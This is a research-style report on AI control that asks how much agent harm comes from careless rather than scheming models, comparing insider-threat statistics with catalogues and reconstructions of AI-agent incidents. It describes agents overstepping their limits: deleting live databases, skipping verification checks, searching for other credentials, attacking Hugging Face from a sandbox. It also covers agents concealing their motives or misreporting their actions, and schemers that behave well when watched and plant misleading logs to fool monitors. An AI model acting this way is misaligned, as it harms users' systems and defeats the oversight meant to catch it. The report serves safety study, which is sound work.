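# Designing AI control for careless rather than scheming models

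## What separates a careless model from a scheming one?

AI control is the part of AI safety that develops safeguards meant to keep harm low even if nobody can trust the model's intentions. It matters most for agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands or payments, and carries them out through tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes control measures as ones that should withstand deliberate subversion by the AI system. They are aimed at scheming models, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. But an agent can also do serious damage through carelessness, with no hostile purpose, by misjudging a situation or doing more than its user authorised. Safeguards designed for scheming models may or may not stop careless actions.

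In a hypothetical example, two firms each ask an agent to clear out old data, and both agents delete the production database, the live system that holds customers' orders. The first agent mistakes it for a test copy, because the two databases have almost the same name and the passwords for both are in the same configuration file. The second agent knows what it is deleting and does it to sabotage its user. Both agents issue an identical command and do the same damage, and each firm spends a week restoring the lost orders.

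A careless model differs from a scheming one in intent, though that word needs some care when applied to a language model. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, locate a model's intent in its design and prompts, or in behaviour that emerged without anyone asking for it. They also warn against reading human-style deceit into misleading output. We can avoid most of this difficulty by asking whether correcting a false belief would stop the agent. If a careless agent is about to delete a live database and learns that it is live, it stops, because it was acting on a false belief. The same information wouldn't stop a saboteur, which already knows the database is live.

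The other differences follow from this. The careless agent has no reason to hide anything, so it will probably write in its log that it is removing the test copy, which gives any reader a chance to spot the error. But a saboteur may write the same line as a cover story. The careless agent acts whenever it gets confused, while the saboteur can wait until the backup has failed or the one engineer who would notice is on holiday. The saboteur also has good reason to behave well while it expects to be watched, whereas observation makes no difference to the careless agent. The two can still be hard to tell apart after the event, because a saboteur can plausibly claim to have made an honest mistake.

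A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's behaviour and raises alarms. A gate is a check that must pass before an action goes ahead, such as a rule that a second person confirms any deletion of live data. The careless agent and the saboteur issue the same command, so a gate that works saves the database in both cases. The saboteur is harder to monitor, because only the saboteur arranges the evidence it leaves to mislead.

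A careless model could realistically do as much damage as a scheming one. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason argues that how bad an error's outcome is depends far more on circumstances than on state of mind. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while an operator's slip at the controls of a nuclear power station was a necessary part of the Chernobyl disaster. He also complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that every fatal result was caused by a huge blunder, when the cause was often an ordinary slip.

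### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It might use a password it came across, or delete something that seemed to be in the way.
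- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning how many systems or people an action affects if it goes wrong. It might take a shared resource for a test one.
- **Prompt injection.** An attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and these redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

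In the invented pair, the careless agent made an honest mistake and the saboteur was misaligned. The careless class consists of honest mistakes and overeager actions. A prompt-injected agent fits neither class well, because the hostile intent is the attacker's.

Anthropic adds that it does not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it evaluates every release for them. This statement deserves some weight because the company keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. It also calls for the caution that Martin and Mercer urge with human insiders, since capable insiders act covertly and organisations treat a lack of evidence of them as evidence that there are none. Anthropic's defence against all four causes is to block the action, and it has built a classifier to do so. Some actions will still get through, so the cause matters for deciding where to look and what to change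 afterwards.

### How accident and security researchers sort human failures

Accident researchers were classifying human errors long before anyone had to classify those of AI agents. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces Reason's 1990 definition of an error as any planned sequence of activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. Slips and lapses are failures of execution, whether or not the plan was good. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, usually of memory. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself, as when a doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, or a junior colleague does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment.

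Reason distinguishes violations from all of these errors. A person who commits a deliberate violation intends to depart from a rule or safe practice, but does not intend the bad consequences that may follow. Errors arise mainly from missing or neglected information, so better information reduces them, while violations have more to do with motivation and what supervisors tolerate.

Reason's categories fit agents fairly well, though the same behaviour can fall into different ones. An agent that deletes a live database after confusing it with a test copy has made an error resembling what Reason calls misidentification, a kind of slip he traces to expectation and to similarity between the right object and the wrong one. Train drivers have read a red signal as green because they were used to seeing green there. If the agent had instead drawn a false conclusion from the files in front of it, the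 same deletion would be a mistake. Overeager behaviour is a mistake when the agent wrongly supposes its user would approve, but much closer to a violation when the agent goes ahead despite an explicit prohibition.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the methods of accident research directly to agents. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Choices in training and design, together with the circumstances of the task, lead to a cognitive error, in which the agent fails to observe, understand, decide or act as it should. In the invented case, the misread name would be the last link, and an earlier one was the shared password file, which gave an agent with a clean-up job access to live data.

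Security researchers distinguish unintentional from malicious harm by insiders, people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or data. *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), by the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, defines an unintentional insider threat as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access and who, through action or inaction and without malicious intent, unwittingly causes harm to the organisation's resources or makes serious future harm substantially more likely. The team's 2013 definition lacked the word "unwittingly", which stresses that these people largely do not understand what their actions will lead to. The definition also includes people tricked by an outsider. Of the 110 unintentional cases in the team's collection, 44 involved phishing or other social engineering,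 so an unintentional case can still involve an adversary. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), at the same institute, use a single definition of insider threat that covers harm done "either maliciously or unintentionally".

Behavioural scientists at MITRE, an American research organisation, object to treating everyone without malice as negligent. MITRE's *Our Approach* reserves "negligent" for employees who "do know and do not care", and distinguishes them from the mistaken, who make genuine errors, and the outsmarted, whom an adversary has fooled. The scientists worry that without these distinctions managers will pick the wrong remedy. The categories roughly match Anthropic's, as the table shows, although an overeager agent, unlike a negligent employee, is trying to help.

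| Cause (Anthropic) | Nearest type in Reason's scheme | Nearest insider (MITRE) | Class used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Slip, lapse or mistake | Mistaken | Careless |
| Overeager behaviour | Mistake or violation | Negligent | Careless |
| Prompt injection | Mistake induced by an attacker | Outsmarted | Neither |
| Misaligned model | None of these | Malicious | Scheming, if covert |

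Most data on human insiders are too coarse for these distinctions, so "negligent insider" here has a broader meaning than MITRE gives it. It covers anyone who causes harm without meaning to, whether by making a mistake or by ignoring rules. A malicious insider deliberately misuses access to steal, defraud or sabotage.

### The knowing shortcut

A model that knowingly breaks a rule to finish its task is hard to classify as careless or scheming. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent ran a deploy command, which puts new software into service. The command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. In another, an agent met a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access keys without asking anyone. Neither agent was trying to harm its user, but a saboteur would also be expected to bypass safeguards.

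In this report, a forbidden shortcut counts as an overeager action, and therefore as careless, if the agent is still working towards the user's goal and does not hide what it did. If the agent hides the shortcut, the case counts as scheming, because the agent is pursuing something its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Its own account of its work is then no longer safe to rely on.

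Martin and Mercer describe an experiment that falls close to the line between carelessness and scheming. A language model acting as a trader received an insider tip, traded on it despite being told that the company disapproved of insider trading, and then consistently hid its real reasons from its manager. The trade alone would be overeager, since it served the company's aim of making money. The concealment puts the episode on the scheming side. Martin and Mercer offer a more innocent reading, in which management's disapproval had no bearing on how the model pursued its stated goal. That reading explains the trade better than the cover-up, because the model would have had little reason to hide its motives if the disapproval played no part.

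Other writers draw the line elsewhere, often because they want it for a different purpose. Martin and Mercer call an insider intentional if it deliberately does something it knows is illicit and potentially harmful, so they would count a knowing shortcut as intentional. The Software Engineering Institute asks whether the person meant harm. Its example is a guard who doesn't bother to check badges and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. The guard knowingly broke a rule, but without malice. By that standard, the agent that skipped verification was also careless rather than malicious.

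A security team may care less about an agent's motive than about what it did. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, classifies agents as attackers when they exploited vulnerabilities or disabled security defences after running into obstacles on harmless tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts threats by origin. Its "agentic insider threat" is an agent whose training gave it subtly wrong goals, like an apparently loyal employee who has absorbed a distorted version of what the organisation wants. A trained-in habit of finishing the job by any means doesn't clearly fit this category, because the survey's definition also requires that the agent behave correctly under evaluation, and Anthropic has found overeager behaviour in its own internal testing.

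The drawback of classifying the knowing shortcut as careless is that it makes the careless class larger and more mixed. Any estimate of how much harm comes from carelessness will also depend partly on this choice.

### The limits of the insider analogy

Evidence about human insiders is useful only so far as agents resemble them. Martin and Mercer think the resemblance is substantial. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they think the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". However, the word "betrays" fits a saboteur better than someone who misread a label. Agents, like employees, have legitimate access, tend to gain more of it over time, and can develop a harmful disposition before or after joining the organisation.

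AI agents resemble human employees less when many agents run on one model. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compared the risks from AI and humans in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, and a reader of the essay contrasted 100 software developers with 100 agents that share a model. If one developer repeatedly pushes broken code into the live system, the firm can dismiss that person and lose about 1% of the team, but any remedy for one misbehaving agent affects all 100. If one agent is prone to carelessly confuse two databases, so are its copies, and a copy that checks its work may well overlook the error. But a correction that works reaches every copy at once, which staff training cannot do.

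Speed is another difference. Another reader of the essay pointed out that organisations guard against accidents largely by slowing people down, typically by requiring a colleague's sign-off, and that acting slowly limits the damage anyone can do. An agent can run a long series of commands before a colleague has read the first. Shlegeris himself stresses that agents, like outsiders, may outnumber the staff who guard against them, even though they need the broad, fine-grained access of insiders. Code review and similar precautions depend on human labour, which does not grow with the number of agents.

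The threat of sanctions also deters employees from dishonesty, because a firm can fire them or call the police. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) notes that this deterrent does not apply to agents, which also differ from employees in their speed and in how many could pose a threat at once. Firms can withdraw a model that performs badly, as one participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's essay objected, but withdrawing it after it has done damage is not the same as deterring it.

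The loss of deterrence matters more for deliberate harm than for honest mistakes. Nobody chooses to make an error, so the threat of punishment does little to prevent one even among people. Deterrence does more to prevent violations, because employees who cut corners respond to what their colleagues and supervisors will tolerate. An agent that skips a check faces no such social pressure, so the analogy between agents and employees is strongest for plain mistakes and weakest for overeager behaviour and sabotage.

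Martin and Mercer observe that language models, unlike people, can take many automated tests very quickly. A firm could test an agent on the same two databases a thousand times and count the wrong deletions. The count would be a fair estimate of the risk from a careless agent, which behaves the same way in a realistic test as it does at work, but it would be of little use if the agent were scheming and recognised the test.

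## How much of the insider harm in organisations is careless?

The evidence on careless employees comes from surveys and breach reports, because nobody can put a workforce through a thousand repeated trials. In most of this evidence, careless insiders cause about twice as many incidents as malicious ones. But the ratio depends heavily on the definitions used, and none of the sources can include malice that nobody noticed.

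### The Ponemon study

The fullest cost figures come from a long-running survey by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm. For its *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and analysed 7,490 incidents. They counted an event as an incident if it diminished a company's core data, networks or enterprise systems.

The institute sorts incidents into three categories by who caused them. Negligent insiders leave devices unsecured, ignore policies on confidential data or forget to install updates. The other two categories are malicious insiders and credential theft, in which an outsider steals an employee's login, often by phishing, and uses it to pose as them. The first two columns below give the institute's averages, and the other columns are calculated from them.

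| Cause | Incidents per organisation per year | Cost per incident | Yearly cost per organisation | Share of incidents | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent insider | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million | 54% | 53% |
| Malicious insider | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million | 25% | 24% |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million | 21% | 23% |
| All | 25.4 | about $766,000 | $19.5 million | 100% | 100% |

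Negligent insiders cost organisations 2.2 times as much per year as malicious ones because negligent incidents happen 2.2 times as often. The average negligent incident costs only $4,982 more than the average malicious one, a difference of less than 1%. At their present frequency, malicious incidents would have to cost an average of about $1.64 million each to match the annual cost of negligence. Excluding credential theft, where an outsider does the harm, negligent insiders cause 69% of incidents.

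The published figures don't quite agree. The institute gives the shares of incidents as 53%, 27% and 20%, but its average numbers of incidents per organisation yield 54%, 25% and 21%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* (2026) presents the published percentages as shares of cost, but they don't match the cost shares either. The totals differ more, since 7,490 incidents across 354 organisations is 21.2 each, while the three averages add up to 25.4. That could happen if the institute averaged each type of incident only over the organisations that had experienced it.

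The institute's summary could seriously mislead readers by giving $4.7 million as the average cost per malicious incident, when this is clearly the yearly total for an organisation with 6.3 such incidents. None of these discrepancies is big enough to change the ranking, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of two or three percentage points.

### Weaknesses in the cost figures

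DTEX, which sells products for managing insider risk, sponsored the study. It benefits from a large total, which makes its products look cheap by comparison. It has less obvious reason to prefer a particular split between negligence and malice, since it can sell protection against both.

The choice of organisations is a bigger problem. All 354 had experienced at least one material event caused by an insider, so the averages describe affected organisations, not typical ones. Firms with fewer than 500 staff spent an average of $8.9 million on insider incidents in the year, which is at least $17,800 per employee. Firms with more than 75,000 staff spent an average of $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee. Some costs don't shrink with the size of the firm, but it is hard to believe that small firms in general spend anything like this much. Many of those in the sample had probably had an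 unusually bad year.

For the same reason, the study can't provide a base rate, meaning how often harm occurs among all the people or actions watched. Fourteen negligent incidents a year would be alarming in an office of 50 people but very few for a company of 75,000.

The costs also come mainly from responding to incidents. The institute adds up what organisations spend on monitoring, investigation, escalation, incident response, containment, later analysis and remediation. Containment averages $247,587, about a third of the cost of an incident. Technology, including licence fees and the written-down value of equipment, makes up 30% of the financial consequences, and disruption to employees' work makes up another 19%.

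A security team does much the same work whether an employee emailed the customer list to the wrong address or sold it. It has to find out where the list went, get it back if possible and fix the weakness that let it out. So the two costs may be nearly equal partly because of what the institute measured. The study counts lost revenue, but it would mostly leave out a rival's gain from a stolen design or the distress of customers whose records leaked. Very large single losses are also hard to see in an average.

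Larry Ponemon (2026), the institute's founder, draws on the study in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* to advise organisations to prioritise negligent insiders, because they are the root cause of most incidents. Frequency justifies that priority only if the incidents do similar damage, and the study measures cleanup effort much better than it measures damage.

The study's savings figures call for even more caution. Ponemon Institute reports that privileged access management, which restricts the use of powerful accounts such as administrators', can save an average of $6.1 million. It puts the saving from user behaviour analytics, which looks for departures from a person's usual activity, at $5.1 million. DTEX, the study's sponsor, goes further in its *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), claiming that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven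 incidents and save $8.2 million, and that the return on such programmes is "now proven".

These are correlations. Organisations that buy the tools may also train their staff better, keep better backups or run tidier networks, and it would take a controlled trial to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the tools. The programme figure is also hard to explain by prevention alone. Seven incidents at the average cost come to about $5.4 million, so the other $2.8 million must have come from cheaper incidents or from other differences between the companies.

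### Errors and misuse in breach records

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* provides a check that doesn't depend on Ponemon's interviews. Verizon, the American telecoms company, pools anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. DTEX is one of its research partners. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data has definitely reached someone who had no right to it.

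Outsiders cause most breaches, and insiders are involved in only 12%. Among the insider cases, Verizon counts 1,750 breaches through error and 766 through privilege misuse, its term for insiders deliberately abusing their access. Errors make up 70% of the two combined, almost exactly the careless share in the Ponemon study. The most common errors are sending data to the wrong recipient, setting up a system without proper access controls, and losing things.

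The match is partly luck. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, and Verizon's example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. That person deliberately broke a rule but meant no harm. Ponemon Institute would call this negligence, because its negligent category includes people who don't follow policy. Reclassifying 60% of the 766 misuse breaches as careless would raise the careless share to 88%. This estimate is rough because Verizon often lacks details of a case. It could identify the insider's job in only 89 of the misuse breaches, so the motive figure may rest on a similarly small number.

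The ratio of errors to misuse is also unstable from year to year. Errors accounted for 25% of all breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, while misuse fell from 8% to 7% to 3%. There were about three errors for each case of misuse in the 2024 edition, fewer than two in 2025 and, based on the counts of breaches, 2.3 in 2026. Verizon attributes some of the change in misuse to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

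These records rarely include careless harm that doesn't disclose data, such as an employee accidentally deleting a live database. Of the 1,757 error incidents that Verizon collected, all but seven involved a confirmed disclosure of data. Yet Verizon notes that many of the year's newsworthy outages were accidents, not attacks. The omission matters to anyone worried about AI agents with access to production systems.

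### What regulators receive

The law requires companies to report many breaches, whereas answering a survey is voluntary. American health organisations must report every breach of unsecured patient information, however small, to the Office for Civil Rights at the US health department (HHS), which publishes the figures in its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. In 2024 the office received 74,299 reports of breaches that affected fewer than 500 people. It classed 94% of them as unauthorised access or disclosure, with an average of about three people affected in each.

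This category mixes carelessness with deliberate acts. It includes test results sent to the wrong patient, but also employees who look up the medical records of relatives and colleagues. Such snooping is deliberate, though often done without any wish to steal or damage anything. The only plainly careless categories are loss and improper disposal, which make up 4% of the small breaches. The law also exempts some honest mistakes, such as opening a record in good faith and within the scope of the job, if no further misuse follows. So we can't work out the ratio of careless to malicious insiders from the American figures.

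The number of incidents may be a poor measure of harm. The 74,299 small breaches affected 340,618 people in total, while the 663 larger ones affected about 243 million. Hacking and IT incidents accounted for 99% of those 243 million people. Carelessness can also cause harm on a large scale. One contractor accidentally posted patient information on its website, exposing the data of 483,126 people, more than all the small breaches affected together.

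Around 75% of the breaches that organisations in Britain reported to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in the first quarter of 2025 were non-cyber, according to *You've been warned* (2025), by the law firm Slaughter and May. Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) reports that misdirected email was the most common type of incident in the last quarter of 2024, at 21% of reports. Breaches of employees' own data were split more evenly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Employee Data Breaches Surge to Seven-Year High* gives 2,304 non-cyber cases and 1,568 cyber cases for 2025.

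The ICO's *Glossary of terms* describes one field for whether a breach was cyber or non-cyber, and another for how it happened and whether the act was deliberate. A non-cyber breach can therefore be deliberate, as when a burglar takes a laptop or a clerk walks out with a folder of personnel files. The 75% figure is good evidence that hackers don't cause most reported breaches in Britain, but weaker evidence about insiders' intentions.

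The number of people affected isn't a good measure of harm either. Slaughter and May cite a Ministry of Defence spreadsheet, accidentally disclosed in 2022, with details of over 18,000 people connected with the Afghan relocation programme. The breach was small by American hospital standards, yet the government had to set up a secret relocation scheme for people on the list.

### IBM's much higher cost for malice

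In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a breach by a malicious insider costs $4.92 million on average, more than any other kind. That is 6.6 times Ponemon's figure for a malicious incident. If each of the 6.3 malicious incidents in Ponemon's average organisation cost as much as IBM's average, they would total $31 million a year, well above the $19.5 million that the organisation loses to all insider incidents.

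The two studies differ because they measure different events, even though Ponemon Institute carried out the research for both. IBM looks only at organisations that have suffered a substantial data breach. The 2026 edition covers breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). An employee who sends one file to the wrong customer would fall far below that range. IBM's total also includes lost sales and departing customers. Together with detection and escalation, these make up about 63% of the cost of an average breach in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

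Malice seems to add little to IBM's figure. The average breach of any kind cost $4.99 million in the 2026 edition, up 12% according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), so the average a year earlier was about $4.45 million. A malicious insider's breach therefore cost only about 10% more than the average one. Most of the gap between $742,125 and $4.92 million comes from comparing ordinary incidents with big breaches.

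IBM's data are less useful for estimating how often insider harm is careless. AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* says the 2025 edition attributed 51% of breaches to malicious attacks, 26% to human error and 23% to IT failure. The malicious share combines outside criminals with insiders, so it doesn't show how many insiders meant harm.

### Why the definitions matter

Of the sources used here, only the Ponemon Institute and Verizon count careless and deliberate insiders separately. Even with the same data, the careless share depends on a few choices about what to include.

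| Data and definition | Careless | Deliberate | Careless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, all incidents | 1,757 | 1,141 | 61% |
| Ponemon Institute, without credential theft | 13.8 per year | 6.3 per year | 69% |
| Verizon, confirmed breaches | 1,750 | 766 | 70% |
| Ponemon Institute, with credential theft as careless | 19.1 per year | 6.3 per year | 75% |
| Verizon, confirmed breaches, with convenience as careless | about 2,210 | about 306 | 88% |

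The most important choice is whether to count people who knowingly break a rule but mean no harm as careless. Counting them raises the careless share of Verizon's breaches from 70% to 88%. The same choice arises with an AI agent that skips a failed check to finish its task. Someone who counts that agent as careless should use the 88% when comparing agents with employees, and someone who groups deliberate rule-breaking with malice should use the 70%.

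Phished employees are another borderline group. Carnegie Mellon's CERT team counts them as unintentional insiders. If every credential theft in Ponemon's data began with an employee falling for a trick, the careless share would be 75%. But some thefts need no mistake by the employee, so 75% is an upper limit.

The answer also depends on who counts as an insider. The ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025) examines 215 reports of breaches caused by insider attacks in education, and students were behind more than half of them. Almost a third of the incidents involved students who had guessed weak passwords or found them on bits of paper. The Ponemon Institute covers employees and contractors, so a pupil with a teacher's password would look more like a credential thief than a malicious insider.

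The threshold for counting an incident probably matters as much as any of this. Using data from software that detects sensitive files leaving a company, Verizon also analysed about 4.3 million events in which non-malicious insiders sent data to untrusted destinations. These events come from different organisations than the 1,750 error breaches, so a ratio of the two numbers would be meaningless. Still, carelessness would account for a far larger share of incidents in a study that counted every careless transfer than in one that counted only proven harm.

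### Malice that nobody notices

All of these counts leave out incidents that nobody discovered, and malicious ones are more likely to be missing. Verizon explains that insider breaches are hard to detect as they happen because insiders use access they legitimately have for their work. A salesperson who downloads the client list may be preparing for a meeting or for a new job with a competitor. Verizon recommends reviewing recent activity whenever someone with access to the most sensitive data leaves. This check has caught many breaches in its collection, and organisations that don't do it presumably miss similar ones.

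Malicious incidents could be as common as careless ones if organisations miss enough of them. In the Ponemon data, each organisation found 6.3 malicious incidents a year and would have to have missed another 7.5 to match the number of negligent ones. That means missing more than half of all malicious incidents and none of the negligent ones. In Verizon's data, with the convenience cases counted as careless, organisations would have to miss about six out of seven malicious breaches. Nobody has measured the Share they actually miss. Because malicious insiders try not to be caught, missing half seems plausible, while missing six out of seven would be more surprising.

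Organisations miss careless incidents too. When someone puts a database online without access controls, a security researcher often finds it and tries to tell the owner. Verizon says it doesn't know how often someone with worse intentions found the database first and copied it. Many misaddressed emails must also go unreported because the recipient deletes them. But those emails are mostly harmless, whereas a thief who escapes notice may well be one of the more capable ones and has more time to do damage.

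Undetected malice distorts the cost figures even more than the incident counts. The cost figures consist mainly of spending on investigation, containment and cleanup, and an organisation doesn't do any of these for a theft it hasn't discovered. Such a theft therefore adds almost nothing to the total, however much the stolen data was worth.

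## How much of the recorded harm by AI agents is careless?

Like the insider figures, records of harm by AI agents include only what somebody noticed and reported. In these records, most of the damage that agents have done in ordinary use looks careless. The share is around 85% in a catalogue from November 2026 and about half that in another, probably because the second also counts people who use agents to attack others. Serious harm that anyone can firmly trace to a scheming model is rare in all the records.

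### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that collects public reports of harm by agents, rebuilds the incidents offline and tests whether current models make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept the 199 in which a verified report showed that the agent's own choice of action caused the harm, leaving out failures of the vendor's infrastructure and cases in which the agent's owner meant to do harm.

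In 89 of the 199 incidents, security researchers were demonstrating an attack on a product, so nearly all of these involve an adversary, and 76 are prompt injections. Only 72 incidents harmed real users or organisations. Of those, 62 (86%) had no attacker and two were prompt injections. Researchers' demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to the kinds of incidents that have caused harm.

The table gives the most common causes of the 72 incidents.

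| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file path, recipient or amount | 23 | 32% |
| Unchecked authority | Did roughly what the user asked, but took a drastic step that a person would have needed approval for | 21 | 29% |
| Goal overreach | Left the scope of its task to reach its goal | 10 | 14% |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule | 7 | 10% |
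| Other | | 11 | 15% |

An incident with no attacker could be careless or scheming. The first two causes look plainly careless, and they account for 61% of the incidents. Goal overreach and instruction disregard include knowing shortcuts, which count here as overeager if the agent doesn't hide them. Adding these two causes raises the share to 85%. Verizon's data on human insiders gave a similar range, from 70% to 88%, for the same reason.

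Some incidents were much more than careless slips, even though no attacker caused them. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations in sandboxes, computing environments that it meant to be isolated. Some agents faced an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody told them to do this. They were still trying to finish their evaluation tasks, so "overeager" is a defensible label, but it groups them with an agent that deletes one more folder than it should.

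Language models assigned the labels, and another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first answers. It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases. If all six disagreements were incidents wrongly labelled as attacker-free, the attacker-free share would fall from 86% to 78%. The breakdown by cause is less certain, because the two sets of labels matched in only 55 cases.

Among the 199 incidents, those without an attacker also grew faster, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The increase can't show whether a typical agent became more careless without a count of how many agents were in use each year.

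### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

A report may be wrong about the cause, so Wang and colleagues test the explanations experimentally. Their main example is the best-known deletion by an agent, in which Replit's coding agent wiped entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked and violated his instructions.

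Wang and colleagues give no weight to explanations of this kind, because agents often misreport what they did. They test a different explanation, that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In their reconstruction, a user asks an agent to repair a broken search function during a code freeze. The agent changes the code and then runs the tests, as most programmers would. The project's documentation mentions that the tests use the live database. The test setup rebuilds a table there, which erases 1,206 records.

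The researchers also build a matched control, a copy of the same project in which only the blamed hazard is missing. The task, the instructions and the temptation to run the tests are all still there, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database. An agent can behave identically in both versions and do harm in only one. For any model, the effect of the hazard is then

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

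where P is the probability of harm in a session. Because the experimenters set the hazard themselves, the result is more than a correlation, unlike Ponemon's savings figures. Before testing any model, they run a deliberately reckless script through both versions. It must cause harm in the first and never in the second. After each session, a program inspects the database to decide whether harm occurred, so the agent's own account plays no part.

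Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, kept the records in all 60 repeat sessions. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze.

These results make the shared database a credible cause of the original deletion, but they don't prove it. The original agent may have run on a different model, and little is known about the conversation before the deletion. The agent's behaviour in the reconstruction is also arguably more innocent than in the original event. Running a test suite during a code freeze is an easy mistake to make, whereas Lemkin's agent reportedly ran unauthorised commands after he had told it many times to change nothing.

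### How often current models repeat the mistakes

The researchers built 108 such reconstructions, covering 96 incidents, and ran five current models three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in one of 549 without it, a difference of almost 18 percentage points.

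| Model | No attacker | Prompt injection and similar | Malicious component | All reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% | 33% |

All five models did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, as Wang and colleagues stress, though for DeepSeek's model the difference is a single point. Malicious components planted by attackers, such as a plug-in that the user installs in good faith, did the most harm of all. When all kinds of attack are combined, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one. So although attackers account for little of the real-world harm in the catalogue, current models are not especially resistant to attack.

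The 18% to 33% range is not a base rate for ordinary tasks, because every reconstruction contains a trap that had reportedly already caught an agent, and most ordinary tasks contain none.

The researchers reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the study's 108 reconstructions, but the five current models did so in only 57 (53%) in the main runs. In another 23, the mistake occurred only with an older or weaker model, which suggests that newer models avoid some kinds of careless mistakes. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers tested later, caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset of 63 reconstructions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. Even so, an agent's surroundings mattered far more than which of these models it ran on. Differences between the reconstructions explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while the choice of model explained only 2%.

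### Whether a warning stops the agent

If an agent is merely careless, correcting its false belief should stop it from causing harm. Wang and colleagues come close to testing this. For each model, they took seven to eleven reconstructions in which it had caused harm in at least two of three sessions, then reran them, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Share of sessions with harm, across the five models |
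|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A note of equal length that doesn't mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note that states the relevant fact | 58% to 82% |
| The task names a safe way to do the job | 17% to 60% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

The notes appeared after each tool output, so the agent read them while it worked. In the Replit case, the most effective note warned that the tests would delete the live database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that stated only the bare fact left harm at 58%, and adding the consequence almost eliminated it. This fits an honest mistake, in which the model had the information it needed but failed to work out what would follow. A schemer might also stop if it took the warning as a sign that somebody was watching, so the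 test can't rule out scheming, though nothing in these sessions requires that explanation.

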